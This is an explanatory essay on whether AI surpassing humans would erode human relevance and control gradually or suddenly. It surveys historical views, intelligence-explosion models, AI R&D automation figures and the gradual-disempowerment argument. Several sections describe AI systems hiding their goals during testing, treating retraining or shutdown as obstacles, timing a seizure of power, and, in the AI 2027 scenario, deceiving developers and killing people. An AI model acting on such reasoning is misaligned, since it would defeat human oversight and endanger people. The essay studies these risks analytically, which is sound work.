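# Whether human relevance is lost gradually or suddenly when AI exceeds human ability

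## Relevance, control, and what gradual and sudden mean

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), human relevance means doing work, or giving consent, that others cannot easily do without. Since the nineteenth century, writers have asked whether people would stay relevant once machines outperformed them, and whether they would stay in control if they did not. As of December 2026, AI systems outperform people at many tasks. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they write most of the code at leading AI companies. Methods for making these systems do what people intend, and for detecting when they do not, remain imperfect.

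Writers on the subject fall into roughly four camps. The first expects people to lose control in a single decisive episode, probably after AI takes over improving AI and sets off what the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. The second, which includes Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects people to lose influence gradually as firms, governments and audiences replace them with AI in one role after another, without any AI having to seize power. The third thinks machines can improve steadily for decades and still make people obsolete within a few years, because employers have little reason to switch until machines are better value. The fourth expects people to stay relevant for a long time, either because AI will leave gaps that only people can fill or because humans are, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee put it in *Labor in the Second Machine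 Age*, "a deeply social species".

### Being needed, being in charge and living well

A group of people has relevance when others would be noticeably less able to get what they want without that group's work, consent or participation. Control is the ability to decide what happens and to correct it afterwards, whether or not anyone needs one's work. Welfare is how well people's lives go for them, including their health, their comfort, the company they keep and whether they find what they do worth doing. Disempowerment here means a loss of control so broad that people in general can no longer shape their society's course.

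Of these terms, control has caused the most trouble. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss "loss of control" at length seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable and whose outcome is not already certain. This is different from control over the AI itself. A society could keep its machines obedient and still fail to get what it wants, just as a farmer who cannot cook, in their example, stays hungry after a great harvest. AI could also disrupt a food supply so badly that people lose control of it, without any AI gaining control. Chin and colleagues add that control comes in levels and is always relative to somebody. A dictator with an obedient army of machines would have a great deal of control, while the dictator's subjects would have very little.

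Relevance and control often go together, so they are easy to confuse. The table gives a familiar example of each combination of the two.

| | In charge | Not in charge |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed** | Most citizens of a democracy | Serfs, conscripts |
| **Not needed** | Heirs living on capital | Farm animals kept as pets |

A lord's estate would have failed without its serfs, yet the serfs had little say in how the lord ran it. The heirs to a factory can sell it or dismiss its managers, even if it would run just as well without any work from them. A pig that a family keeps as a pet does no work and decides nothing, and whether it is fed next year depends on the family's affection. The table leaves out welfare because lives in any cell can be good or wretched, and the pig may well be more comfortable than the conscript.

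Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people, incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a flourishing life, and disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the shape of civilisation. One can occur without another. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources, and living well on them, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy in which humans have no voice. That would be disenfranchisement with little or no incapacitation, and Bales leaves it partly open whether the word "disempowerment" fits.

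Bales also gives a reason to doubt that being needed always protects people. A power-seeking AI system that could profit from human labour would have a motive to command it, as lords had with serfs. A far more capable system would have less of this motive, because it would gain little from human labour and might have little to fear from human resistance. But it would also have less reason not to harm people, and it might remake the world in ways that incidentally hurt them.

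*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies the "situational" disempowerment of individual users of AI assistants, which it treats as less permanent and pervasive than the society-wide kind discussed so far. But it suggests how the first could lead to the second. Before people compete with autonomous AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win on efficiency while the assistants pull the teams' output away from human values, much important work could drift from what people care about even though people are still doing it. Like the serfs, these people would be needed but not in charge, though they might not realize it.

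### The idea before 2008

Early writers on machine superiority disagreed more about what place people would end up in than about whether they would lose their current one. Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius", describes machines as a new kingdom of life that people are breeding. Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. They would be treated well and still be needed, because machines would depend on them for feeding, repair and reproduction. People would lose control "day by day". Butler, not entirely in earnest, called for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and added that if anyone thought this impossible, human servitude had already begun.

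Alan Turing expected the same outcome as Butler, but at a faster pace. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he reckoned that once machine thinking had started it would soon outstrip human powers. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, much as in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had reworked the letter. Turing thought intellectuals who feared for their jobs were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up. At about the same time, the mathematician Norbert Wiener made nearly the opposite forecast for factory workers. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour.

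The comparison of workers with horses comes from the economist Wassily Leontief, who used it in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) and gave the best-known version in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). Leontief argued that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that the role of human labour would shrink as that of horses did when tractors arrived. Lower wages could delay this, just as smaller oats rations could have delayed the switch to tractors, but only for a while, because tractors can keep improving and there is a limit to how little a horse can eat.

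Leontief joked that horses would have fared very differently if they could have voted and joined a political party, and that Congress might have put all the unemployed ones out to pasture. For people, he proposed shorter hours and income transfers. He reassured those who feared idleness that it had not seemed to demoralise the upper classes of Victorian England, some of whom hunted while others went into politics or wrote great poetry. In effect, his proposal would move the whole population into the heirs' cell of the table. It works only if people's votes still have power after their labour has lost its market value, a condition he did not examine.

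*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought a darker version to a wide readership. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprinted a passage that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had quoted in a book. Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called the killings criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people, and asked who would then make the decisions.

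Kaczynski argued that machines could end up in control without people surrendering power or machines seizing it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the system had grown too complex for humans to run and switching it off "would amount to suicide". If people kept control, he argued, only a tiny elite would have it, and the rest of humanity would be superfluous. The elite might exterminate everyone else if it were ruthless, or look after them if it were kind. People who were looked after might be happy, but they would live as "domestic animals".

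Joy discussed these ideas with others in the field. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book Joy quotes, thought that governments could tax the robot industries and keep people "in high style" on the proceeds, perhaps for a long while, though he expected robots to succeed humanity eventually. The computer designer Danny Hillis said that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to the changes. Hillis found this reassuring, but in Kaczynski's passage people end up trapped because they get used to each step.

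### Three curves

Arguments about whether humans would lose relevance gradually often conflate what AI can do, how much people are needed, and how much people control. Any of these can change gradually while another changes suddenly.

Suppose a person does a job for $100 and an AI service does it equally well for $200, but the AI's price falls by a fifth every year, to $160, $128, $102 and then $82. The person loses no work for three years. In the fourth, an employer who cares only about cost moves all of it to the AI. Ability per dollar has risen smoothly, but relevance has dropped suddenly at the parity threshold, the point where AI does the task as well and as cheaply as the person. Real employers move more slowly and consider more than cost. It is just as easy to construct the opposite case, in which a new model appears overnight with abilities its predecessor lacked, while hospitals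 and courts take years to change procedures that require a human signature.

People can also lose control without losing relevance. A military coup can take control from citizens overnight, though they are still needed as much as they were the day before. The loss can also be gradual, as when officials keep approving recommendations they can no longer check.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write part of this down as a difference between two quantities:

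G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap G widens, even if both grow smoothly. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against inferring too much from this. Neither quantity has an agreed scale. Existing safeguards may still have enough margin as the gap widens, and a constant gap may have been unsafe all along. C_control is also narrower than control as defined above, because it covers restraining AI but not whether people get what they want.

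Relevance is hardly easier to measure, and one common statistic, labor productivity, misleads. Leontief described a telephone exchange where automatic switchboards replace 1,500 operators over five or ten years while the number of calls stays the same. The number of calls per operator, or the "productivity of labor", rises each year, becomes enormous when one operator remains, and is infinite when that one leaves. By this measure, workers would appear increasingly valuable until the exchange no longer needed any.

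### Speed, warning and the way back

Whether ten years is a long time depends on who has to respond. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people can in theory criticise and correct their machines, but that the criticism may arrive long after it has ceased to matter. In his examples, a driver may learn of an obstacle too late to stop the car, and an owner who has set a bottle factory to maximum output may go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen with machines that are faster than people but no more intelligent.

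A change is sudden for a person or institution when it is complete before they can notice it, decide what to do and act. Let D be the time from the first detectable sign to the completed loss, and let R be the total time they need to notice, decide and act. The change is sudden if D is less than R and gradual if D is well above R. Suppose a trade declines over ten years. If the decline shows up in official statistics after four years, a legislature debates it for another four, and the resulting law takes three to have any effect, then R is eleven years and the decline is sudden for that legislature. A fall in share prices over one afternoon, however, is gradual for a trading program that reacts in milliseconds.

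Control often fails because people don't notice that something has gone wrong. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can break at any point, for example when indicators lag behind events. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease whose sufferers may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they no longer sense the position of their bodies. An off switch is of limited use to people who don't know when to press it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises this worry about armed forces, where human authority could shrink in steps too subtle for anyone to detect before it is gone.

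Speed matters less if the loss is easy to repair. An automated payment system that fails abruptly but is restored from backups a day later does little lasting damage. A hospital system that stops training surgeons because machines perform surgery better has decades to reverse that decision, but once the last surgeons who could teach have retired, recovering the skill will take a long time. Wiener's gravest case was a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete.

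Sienicki and Sienicki do not count delegation to AI as permanent disempowerment in itself. People who delegate may keep the right to overrule, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent when none of these offers a realistic way to restore human influence, which can happen even while people survive and prosper. Butler posed a crude version of this test when he asked whether people could still destroy their machines.

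Some scenarios are both gradual and sudden. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes a decisive loss of control, which is an overt and quick takeover, from an accumulative one, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until a trigger causes the loss. An accumulative loss might build up over twenty years and then happen in a week. Two people who agree on every event could still disagree about whether the loss was gradual or sudden, because one measures from the first vulnerability and the other from the trigger.

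## The case for a sudden loss of control

Some writers expect people to lose control suddenly, counting from the event that triggers the loss. On their account, people could go on working, voting and running companies much as before while AI improves, then lose control within days or months to systems that had caused no trouble. The argument has four premises: AI ability does not level off near the human level; AI speeds up AI research, which makes the loss fast; a system whose goals differ from people's has reason to behave well until it can win, which makes the loss a surprise; and a large enough lead is enough for a system to take control.

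### Past the human level

Good (1965) first stated the argument for a sudden loss of control in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. Good concluded that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Most of the later argument is about that condition. Good wanted the machine built early because he thought human survival depended on it.

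Good's reasoning starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, argues in *The Problem* (2025) that AI would probably not stay at the human level for long. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A developer who wants ten times the computing power can often connect ten times as many chips, which is impossible with a brain. Evolution also never selected brains for physics or mental arithmetic, so the best human scientists are unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible.

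MIRI goes further and claims that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, a critic objected that this was false of chess, essay writing, programming and recognising dogs in pictures. A defender of the essay agreed that the sentence exaggerated, and suggested saying instead that once AI competes with professionals at all, people usually cannot keep up for more than a handful of years. This milder claim is enough to show that AI can surpass human ability, but the critic answered that it complicates the argument for a takeover, because several years with AI at roughly human ability would give people a clear warning and AI helpers to prepare with. If the milder claim is right, a sudden loss of control would require something to shorten that period.

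### Good behaviour as a strategy

Companies want AI that can finish long projects despite surprises, and MIRI argues that this ability is nearly the same thing as pursuing a goal. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has no feelings about its opponent, but when the opponent blocks its plan, it finds another way to win. Even without an instinct for self-preservation, a system that pursued goals in the wider world as persistently would treat an off switch or an attempt to retrain it as an obstacle, because either would make almost any goal harder to achieve.

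Developers also cannot reliably choose an AI system's goals. They reward a model's outputs, and many different goals could lead to the same outputs. A system might therefore learn which behavior earns approval while pursuing a different goal. If it also understood its situation, it would do best by cooperating for as long as people could correct it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the moment when such a system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

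If Bostrom is right, good conduct is weak evidence of good goals. Suppose an honest system passes a safety test 99 times in 100 and a deceptive one passes 98 times. A pass should then barely change the tester's estimate of how likely the system is to be honest.

There is some evidence that concealment can survive testing. MIRI cites *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 Anthropic experiment in which a model hid secret instructions from its evaluators and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie to them. The researchers had planted the instructions, so the experiment shows that a hidden aim can persist but does not show how often ordinary training would produce one.

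### What a lead is worth

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other superiority great enough to take complete control of the world. MIRI expects a superintelligence to gain one very quickly. As a minimum picture of what a superintelligence could do, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, completing about two hundred years of thought every week.

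MIRI concedes that faster thinking does not speed up everything else. A car that is a hundred times faster does not get the groceries home a hundred times sooner, because the traffic and the time in the shop stay the same, and new technology likewise needs tests. MIRI answers that a very fast thinker would work around slow tests as designers of space probes do, with careful planning and cheap simulations. It might also prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can be tested quickly. This is probably the least supported step in the argument. Designers of space probes can simulate so much because other people spent centuries measuring the physics, and nobody knows how much of an unfamiliar technology a superintelligence could work out from existing data.

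Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence would win, though they do not claim to know how, just as someone playing chess against Stockfish can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes one way people could suddenly lose control. A fictional American company hands more and more of its research to AI. By September 2027 its best system makes about a year's worth of progress every week, and most of the human researchers can no longer contribute usefully. Staff then find signs that the system is misleading them. A small committee must decide whether to restrict it while a Chinese rival is close behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using the system, which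 builds a successor to serve its own aims, and officials come to trust the successor. It kills nearly everyone in 2030, once robots can run the economy. By then, people have lacked real control for more than two years, though few of them know it.

People could also hold a decisive lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats AI takeover and the concentration of power as separate challenges. A company or government that gained such a lead with obedient AI would take control from everyone else just as suddenly as an AI would.

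### Employed until the last day

If the argument is right, people lose control before they lose relevance, and they may still have useful, well-paid work until the day of the takeover.

One reason to expect a sudden loss of control is that companies may automate AI research before most other work. The essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that a company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate only AI research, and has little reason to automate other jobs except to raise or earn money. Accountants and nurses might then keep their jobs because nobody had yet tried hard to replace them. The exception is large, since AI companies earn money by selling to accountants and hospitals, but the essay explains how AI research could be fully automated while most other work still needed people.

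Another reason is that AI depends on people for physical work. Until robots can run power stations, mines and chip factories, an AI system that got rid of people would soon stop working. Butler's machines depended on people for feeding and repair, and a system planning a takeover would have the same motive to keep its human workforce healthy and calm. MIRI expects such a system to become indispensable or stay undetectable until it can strike decisively. Employment could stay high during this period, and an economist watching wages and payrolls would see no sign of the danger.

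Being useful to AI would not protect people for long either. Some economists appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that a party worse at everything can still gain from trade. MIRI replies that the principle fails once the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it.

People near the top might notice a change in their own work. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) compared today's AI researchers to managers with AI employees. Once AI does all the research, the human researchers would be more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on AI-written explanations to know what was going on. Kokotajlo put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 50%. A company must legally have a board, but a board that gets all its information from the staff may have little control.

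### Whether the feedback speeds up or fades

Even if better machines design better machines, progress won't necessarily explode, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find. A simple model shows how these two effects compete.

Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software and that the hardware is fixed. Software efficiency is the amount of useful work that the software gets out of that hardware, so when efficiency doubles, the AI researchers get twice as much done per month. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. For efficiency to double once, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which means that each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the research also runs twice as fast. Dividing the first factor by the second gives the time each doubling takes, relative to the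 previous one:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

Each doubling is quicker than the last if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | about 40 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,000 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With r = 2, the formula allows any number of doublings within about 41 months. This is impossible in practice because software must eventually reach physical limits, so the model is only useful before that point.

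Estimates of r are rough, partly because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power have grown together in the past, which makes it hard to tell which produced the gains. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. That range covers all three rows of the table.

The starting speed matters too. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, ten doublings take a little over six years, which is an explosion in the mathematical sense but would give a legislature time to act. Progress is already faster than that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or one doubling in less than five months. At that starting speed and with the same r, ten doublings take about two and a half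 years. This figure is only illustrative, because the estimate comes from a period when hardware was growing and people did most of the research.

### Chips and experiments

The model's most doubtful assumption is that AI research needs only software and thought. Researchers spend much of their effort training trial models to see what works, which takes chips and time. A thousand times as many researchers could choose better experiments, but they could not run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips.

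The same problem arises inside a working day. Anthropic says that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, has tried to work out how much this speeds up research. If engineers used to spend half their time on things other than coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the other work limits output less than this or that much of the new code is worth less. One commenter on Kwa's post favoured the second explanation, saying that a team can now try out more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

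Estimates differ on how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress. When Anthropic's staff were reporting large gains from the model Claude Mythos, the company said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a speed-up of about fortyfold, but suggests that fivefold would be enough. The forecasting model from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, implies about eightfold. If the low figures are right, AI that makes researchers only several times faster is enough to change the pace of the whole field.

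AI could also improve hardware by designing better chips and helping build the factories that make them. This feedback would be slower because factories take time to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss an industrial explosion separately from the intelligence explosion that the fixed-hardware model is meant to describe.

### How much AI research AI does

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic released in September 2026, gives figures on the automation of the company's own research. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, told senators that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, Anthropic reached this number by drawing about 15,000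 tasks from its internal records for July, grouping them into categories, and having Claude judge how far AI had automated each category on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

The index measures who does the work, so it is only weak evidence of how fast the research goes. If the remaining tasks delay all the others, a company could reach 90% with only a modest gain in speed. Claude also graded itself, although Anthropic used a separate copy for the final judgment. Lenient grading could explain the index's level more easily than its rise over six months, because a lenient grader would presumably have been lenient in February too.

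Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing company Apollo Research, also cited a test in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Just Showed Us AI Building Itself* reports that a skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to make it about four times as fast. The test has a fixed goal and a result that is easy to measure. It shows that Claude is very good at a kind of work that AI companies do constantly, but it does not cover choosing what to work on or waiting for a large experiment to finish, so research as a whole cannot be assumed to have sped up 52 times.

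METR came closest to measuring that factor. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, read internal data on unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

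METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Progress on that index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

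Even so, the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz puts the measured pace several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027* and thinks a naive extrapolation leads to AI that fully automates its own improvement in less than a year.

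That extrapolation assumes that progress will keep accelerating, which is the point in dispute. While AI is taking over research from people, research speeds up whatever the value of r, because more effort goes into it. The value of r would determine only afterwards whether progress kept accelerating or faded. A doubling during the transition is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that an explosion will follow. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that an extreme explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

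### Whether one system could pull ahead

The main objection to the sudden view is that even if progress is fast, no one system could get far enough ahead of all the others to win. The economist Robin Hanson made this case against Yudkowsky in a long debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might discover how to make a machine improve itself, and that the machine could then outpace the rest of the world. Hanson answered that progress mostly comes from many small innovations spread across many firms, which copy, buy and sell one another's work. When farming and then industry sped up economic growth, no single farm or factory took over. Hanson thought machine intelligence could make the world economy double in months or even weeks, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together, with many competing owners.

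Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed the objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will build one that is decent at it, and people will already be using that one everywhere. He therefore expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He also thought that people might lose control even if no single system pulled ahead. His argument was compatible with powerful AI arriving soon, and according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he warned on a podcast in November 2026 that AI might soon surpass human researchers.

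The advantage a lead gives depends on how fast AI is improving. If software efficiency doubles every 12 months, a rival six months behind has software about 70% as efficient as the leader's and can probably still compete. If it doubles every month, the same six-month gap leaves the rival with less than 2% of the leader's efficiency. An intelligence explosion can therefore turn an ordinary commercial lead into a decisive one, even if the leader never makes a discontinuous jump. But the rival may also catch up by stealing the leader's model or by training on its answers.

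The public models of late 2026 look more like Hanson's world. In mid-November the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored within four points of one another on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But companies also keep stronger models to themselves, and the gap between those is not public. METR's data don't settle the question either. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. This may be because earlier tests had understated Anthropic's models, or because its competitors tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

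Defenders of the sudden view also argue that an AI's behaviour can change abruptly even if its ability rises smoothly. For example, a system might value a successful seizure of power at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued obedience at 60. It then gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 60%. If that chance starts at 20% and rises by two points a month, the system obeys for twenty months and attempts to seize power in the next. Similarly, an employer can replace a worker with a machine on a particular day even though the machine's price has been falling steadily.

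The example oversimplifies the system's decision, which would also depend on what might happen if it waited. If it expected its developers to retrain it, or a competitor's AI to overtake it, it might try to take control despite poor odds and fail, which would warn everyone. Such failures are more likely if AI ability rises slowly and many systems compete. Some AI agents misbehaved openly in 2026, long before they could have succeeded in taking control.

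The same dispute ran through the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's essay. A defender of the essay compared AI to a dragon that a city raises from a hatchling. Its keepers learn to handle it while it is small, but they can't find out whether those lessons still work until it is big enough to burn the city down. The defender argued that this is true whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, and that having a hundred dragons with a hundred owners would not change it.

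A critic replied that a difference between testing and real use is not enough by itself to expect failure, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so anyone predicting failure has to say which differences matter. The critic agreed that it matters whether the AI is working against the people testing it, because it may then hide exactly the faults they are looking for. But the critic judged that three years with AI near the human level would make a takeover about a third as likely, because people could use that AI to study and contain its successors. The defender doubted that companies in a race would use those years well, and thought that even if they did, perhaps a third of their solutions would fail the first time they were needed.

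## The case for a gradual loss of influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if AI improves steadily and no system plots against anyone. They think people could hand over control in small pieces, for reasons that look sensible each time, whereas in the sudden scenarios somebody or something takes it from people who want to keep it. The idea has since reached a general audience, including through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* in October 2026.

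### Why institutions serve people

Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people things they want, though unevenly, and Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons for this. First, people steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Second, the systems need human work and thought to function, so whoever is in charge has to keep people alive, trained and willing to work. Even a dictator who despises the public needs people to grow food, repair roads and guard the palace. This tendency of a system to serve people because it needs them is called implicit alignment.

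Being needed protects people only as far as they can withhold what others need. Serfs could seldom do this because they could not easily leave. After the plague of 1348 killed a large part of England's workforce, the survivors could bargain, and wages rose even though Parliament passed a law against it.

Kulveit and colleagues claim in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version of their paper for the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, that institutions have kept serving people's interests only because they could not function without people. This is hard to test because, as they acknowledge, nobody has ever seen a society that did not need people. Need is clearly not the only reason people do things for one another, since parents look after babies without needing their work, but affection probably counts for less in the large institutions the claim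 is about.

It is also unclear how well institutions serve people today. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the EA Forum, asks how good the starting point has to be for the argument to work, and whether a society that has already become worse at telling true from false would notice further decline. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often do a terrible job and that people get by because there is so much wealth to spare. If he is right, institutions could become much worse before most people felt the effects.

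### The economy, the state and culture

A company that replaces its accountants with AI saves money, and a competitor that keeps its accountants has to charge more or earn less. Both companies can respond to this pressure without considering the future of humanity. Earlier machines took over some jobs but left people free to do others. Kulveit and colleagues consider AI that competes for almost all jobs, including new ones, so that human labour earns a shrinking share of income.

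Most people also influence what the economy produces by spending their wages. Suppose that wages pay for $60 of every $100 spent, and that AI then doubles total spending while wages stay the same. Workers now account for $60 of every $200. They are no poorer, and cheaper goods may make them better off, but a company looking for growth will design its products for whoever spends the other $140. Companies still need customers, but those customers can be the owners of AI, governments and other companies.

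Shareholders would keep an income and a vote at company meetings. This helps people who own a lot of shares, and a government could spread the benefit by giving everyone a stake. Defenders of the gradual view doubt that this would be enough, because many people own almost nothing and it is hard to keep savings diversified when the most valuable companies may be new every few years. Owning a company is also different from directing it. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen assumed in his reply to the paper that humans would own every AI system and so control it. Mowshowitz expects many owners to let their systems act alone, because waiting for permission would slow the systems down.

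A government depends on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives the public some power over it. Tax revenue falls if people stop working or leave the country. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, as much of the Petrograd garrison did in 1917. Officials can delay an order, leak it or resign. AI could eventually provide a government with profits to tax, machines to keep order and software to run its offices. The government would then need the cooperation of far fewer people, even if the constitution had not changed.

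Culture has depended on people to think of songs, rumours and religious doctrines, and on other people to find them worth repeating. Many popular ideas harm those who hold them, but the harm has been limited because an idea that ruins its followers eventually loses them. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, have dwindled to a handful of members. If AI systems write most articles, choose who sees them and discuss them with readers, an idea can spread without anybody having to live by it. Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to friendship. A person whose closest confidant is a program will get part of their outlook from it, and the company that runs the program may care more about keeping that person talking than about their wellbeing.

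### How one loss leads to the next

Any one of these losses might be manageable if everything else kept working well. Voters could tax AI profits to support people whose wages had fallen, and a public that valued human work could shame companies into employing people. But in the conference paper, Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can spend the profits from replacing people on lobbying and changing public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Governments also gain new ways to influence what citizens believe, which makes it harder for citizens to organise.

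A made-up country shows how this could work. It taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and it requires a person to review every refused loan and insurance claim. The review requirement preserves $40 billion in wages and costs companies 5% of their profits. The table gives the country's yearly accounts in billions of dollars.

| | Before AI | With AI | With AI, after repeal of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
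| Wages | 600 | 300 | 260 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,700 | 1,785 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 90 | 78 |
| Tax from profits | 80 | 340 | 357 |
| Wages' share of tax revenue | 69% | 21% | 18% |

Before AI, the rule brings the treasury $12 billion in tax on wages and costs it $4 billion in tax on profits. With AI, it still brings in $12 billion but costs $17 billion. A finance minister who has defended the rule for years can now oppose it even though her goals are the same.

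Other workers could strike in support of the reviewers, but strikes now put much less pressure on the government. Before AI, a month-long general strike would have stopped nearly all production and cost the government about $22 billion, or 8% of a year's revenue. With AI, production continues, and the government loses only a month's tax on wages, about $7.5 billion, or less than 2% of a year's revenue. So the government drops the rule. The reviewers lose their jobs, companies have another $85 billion to invest or spend on lobbying, and the next rule that protects human work is a little harder to defend.

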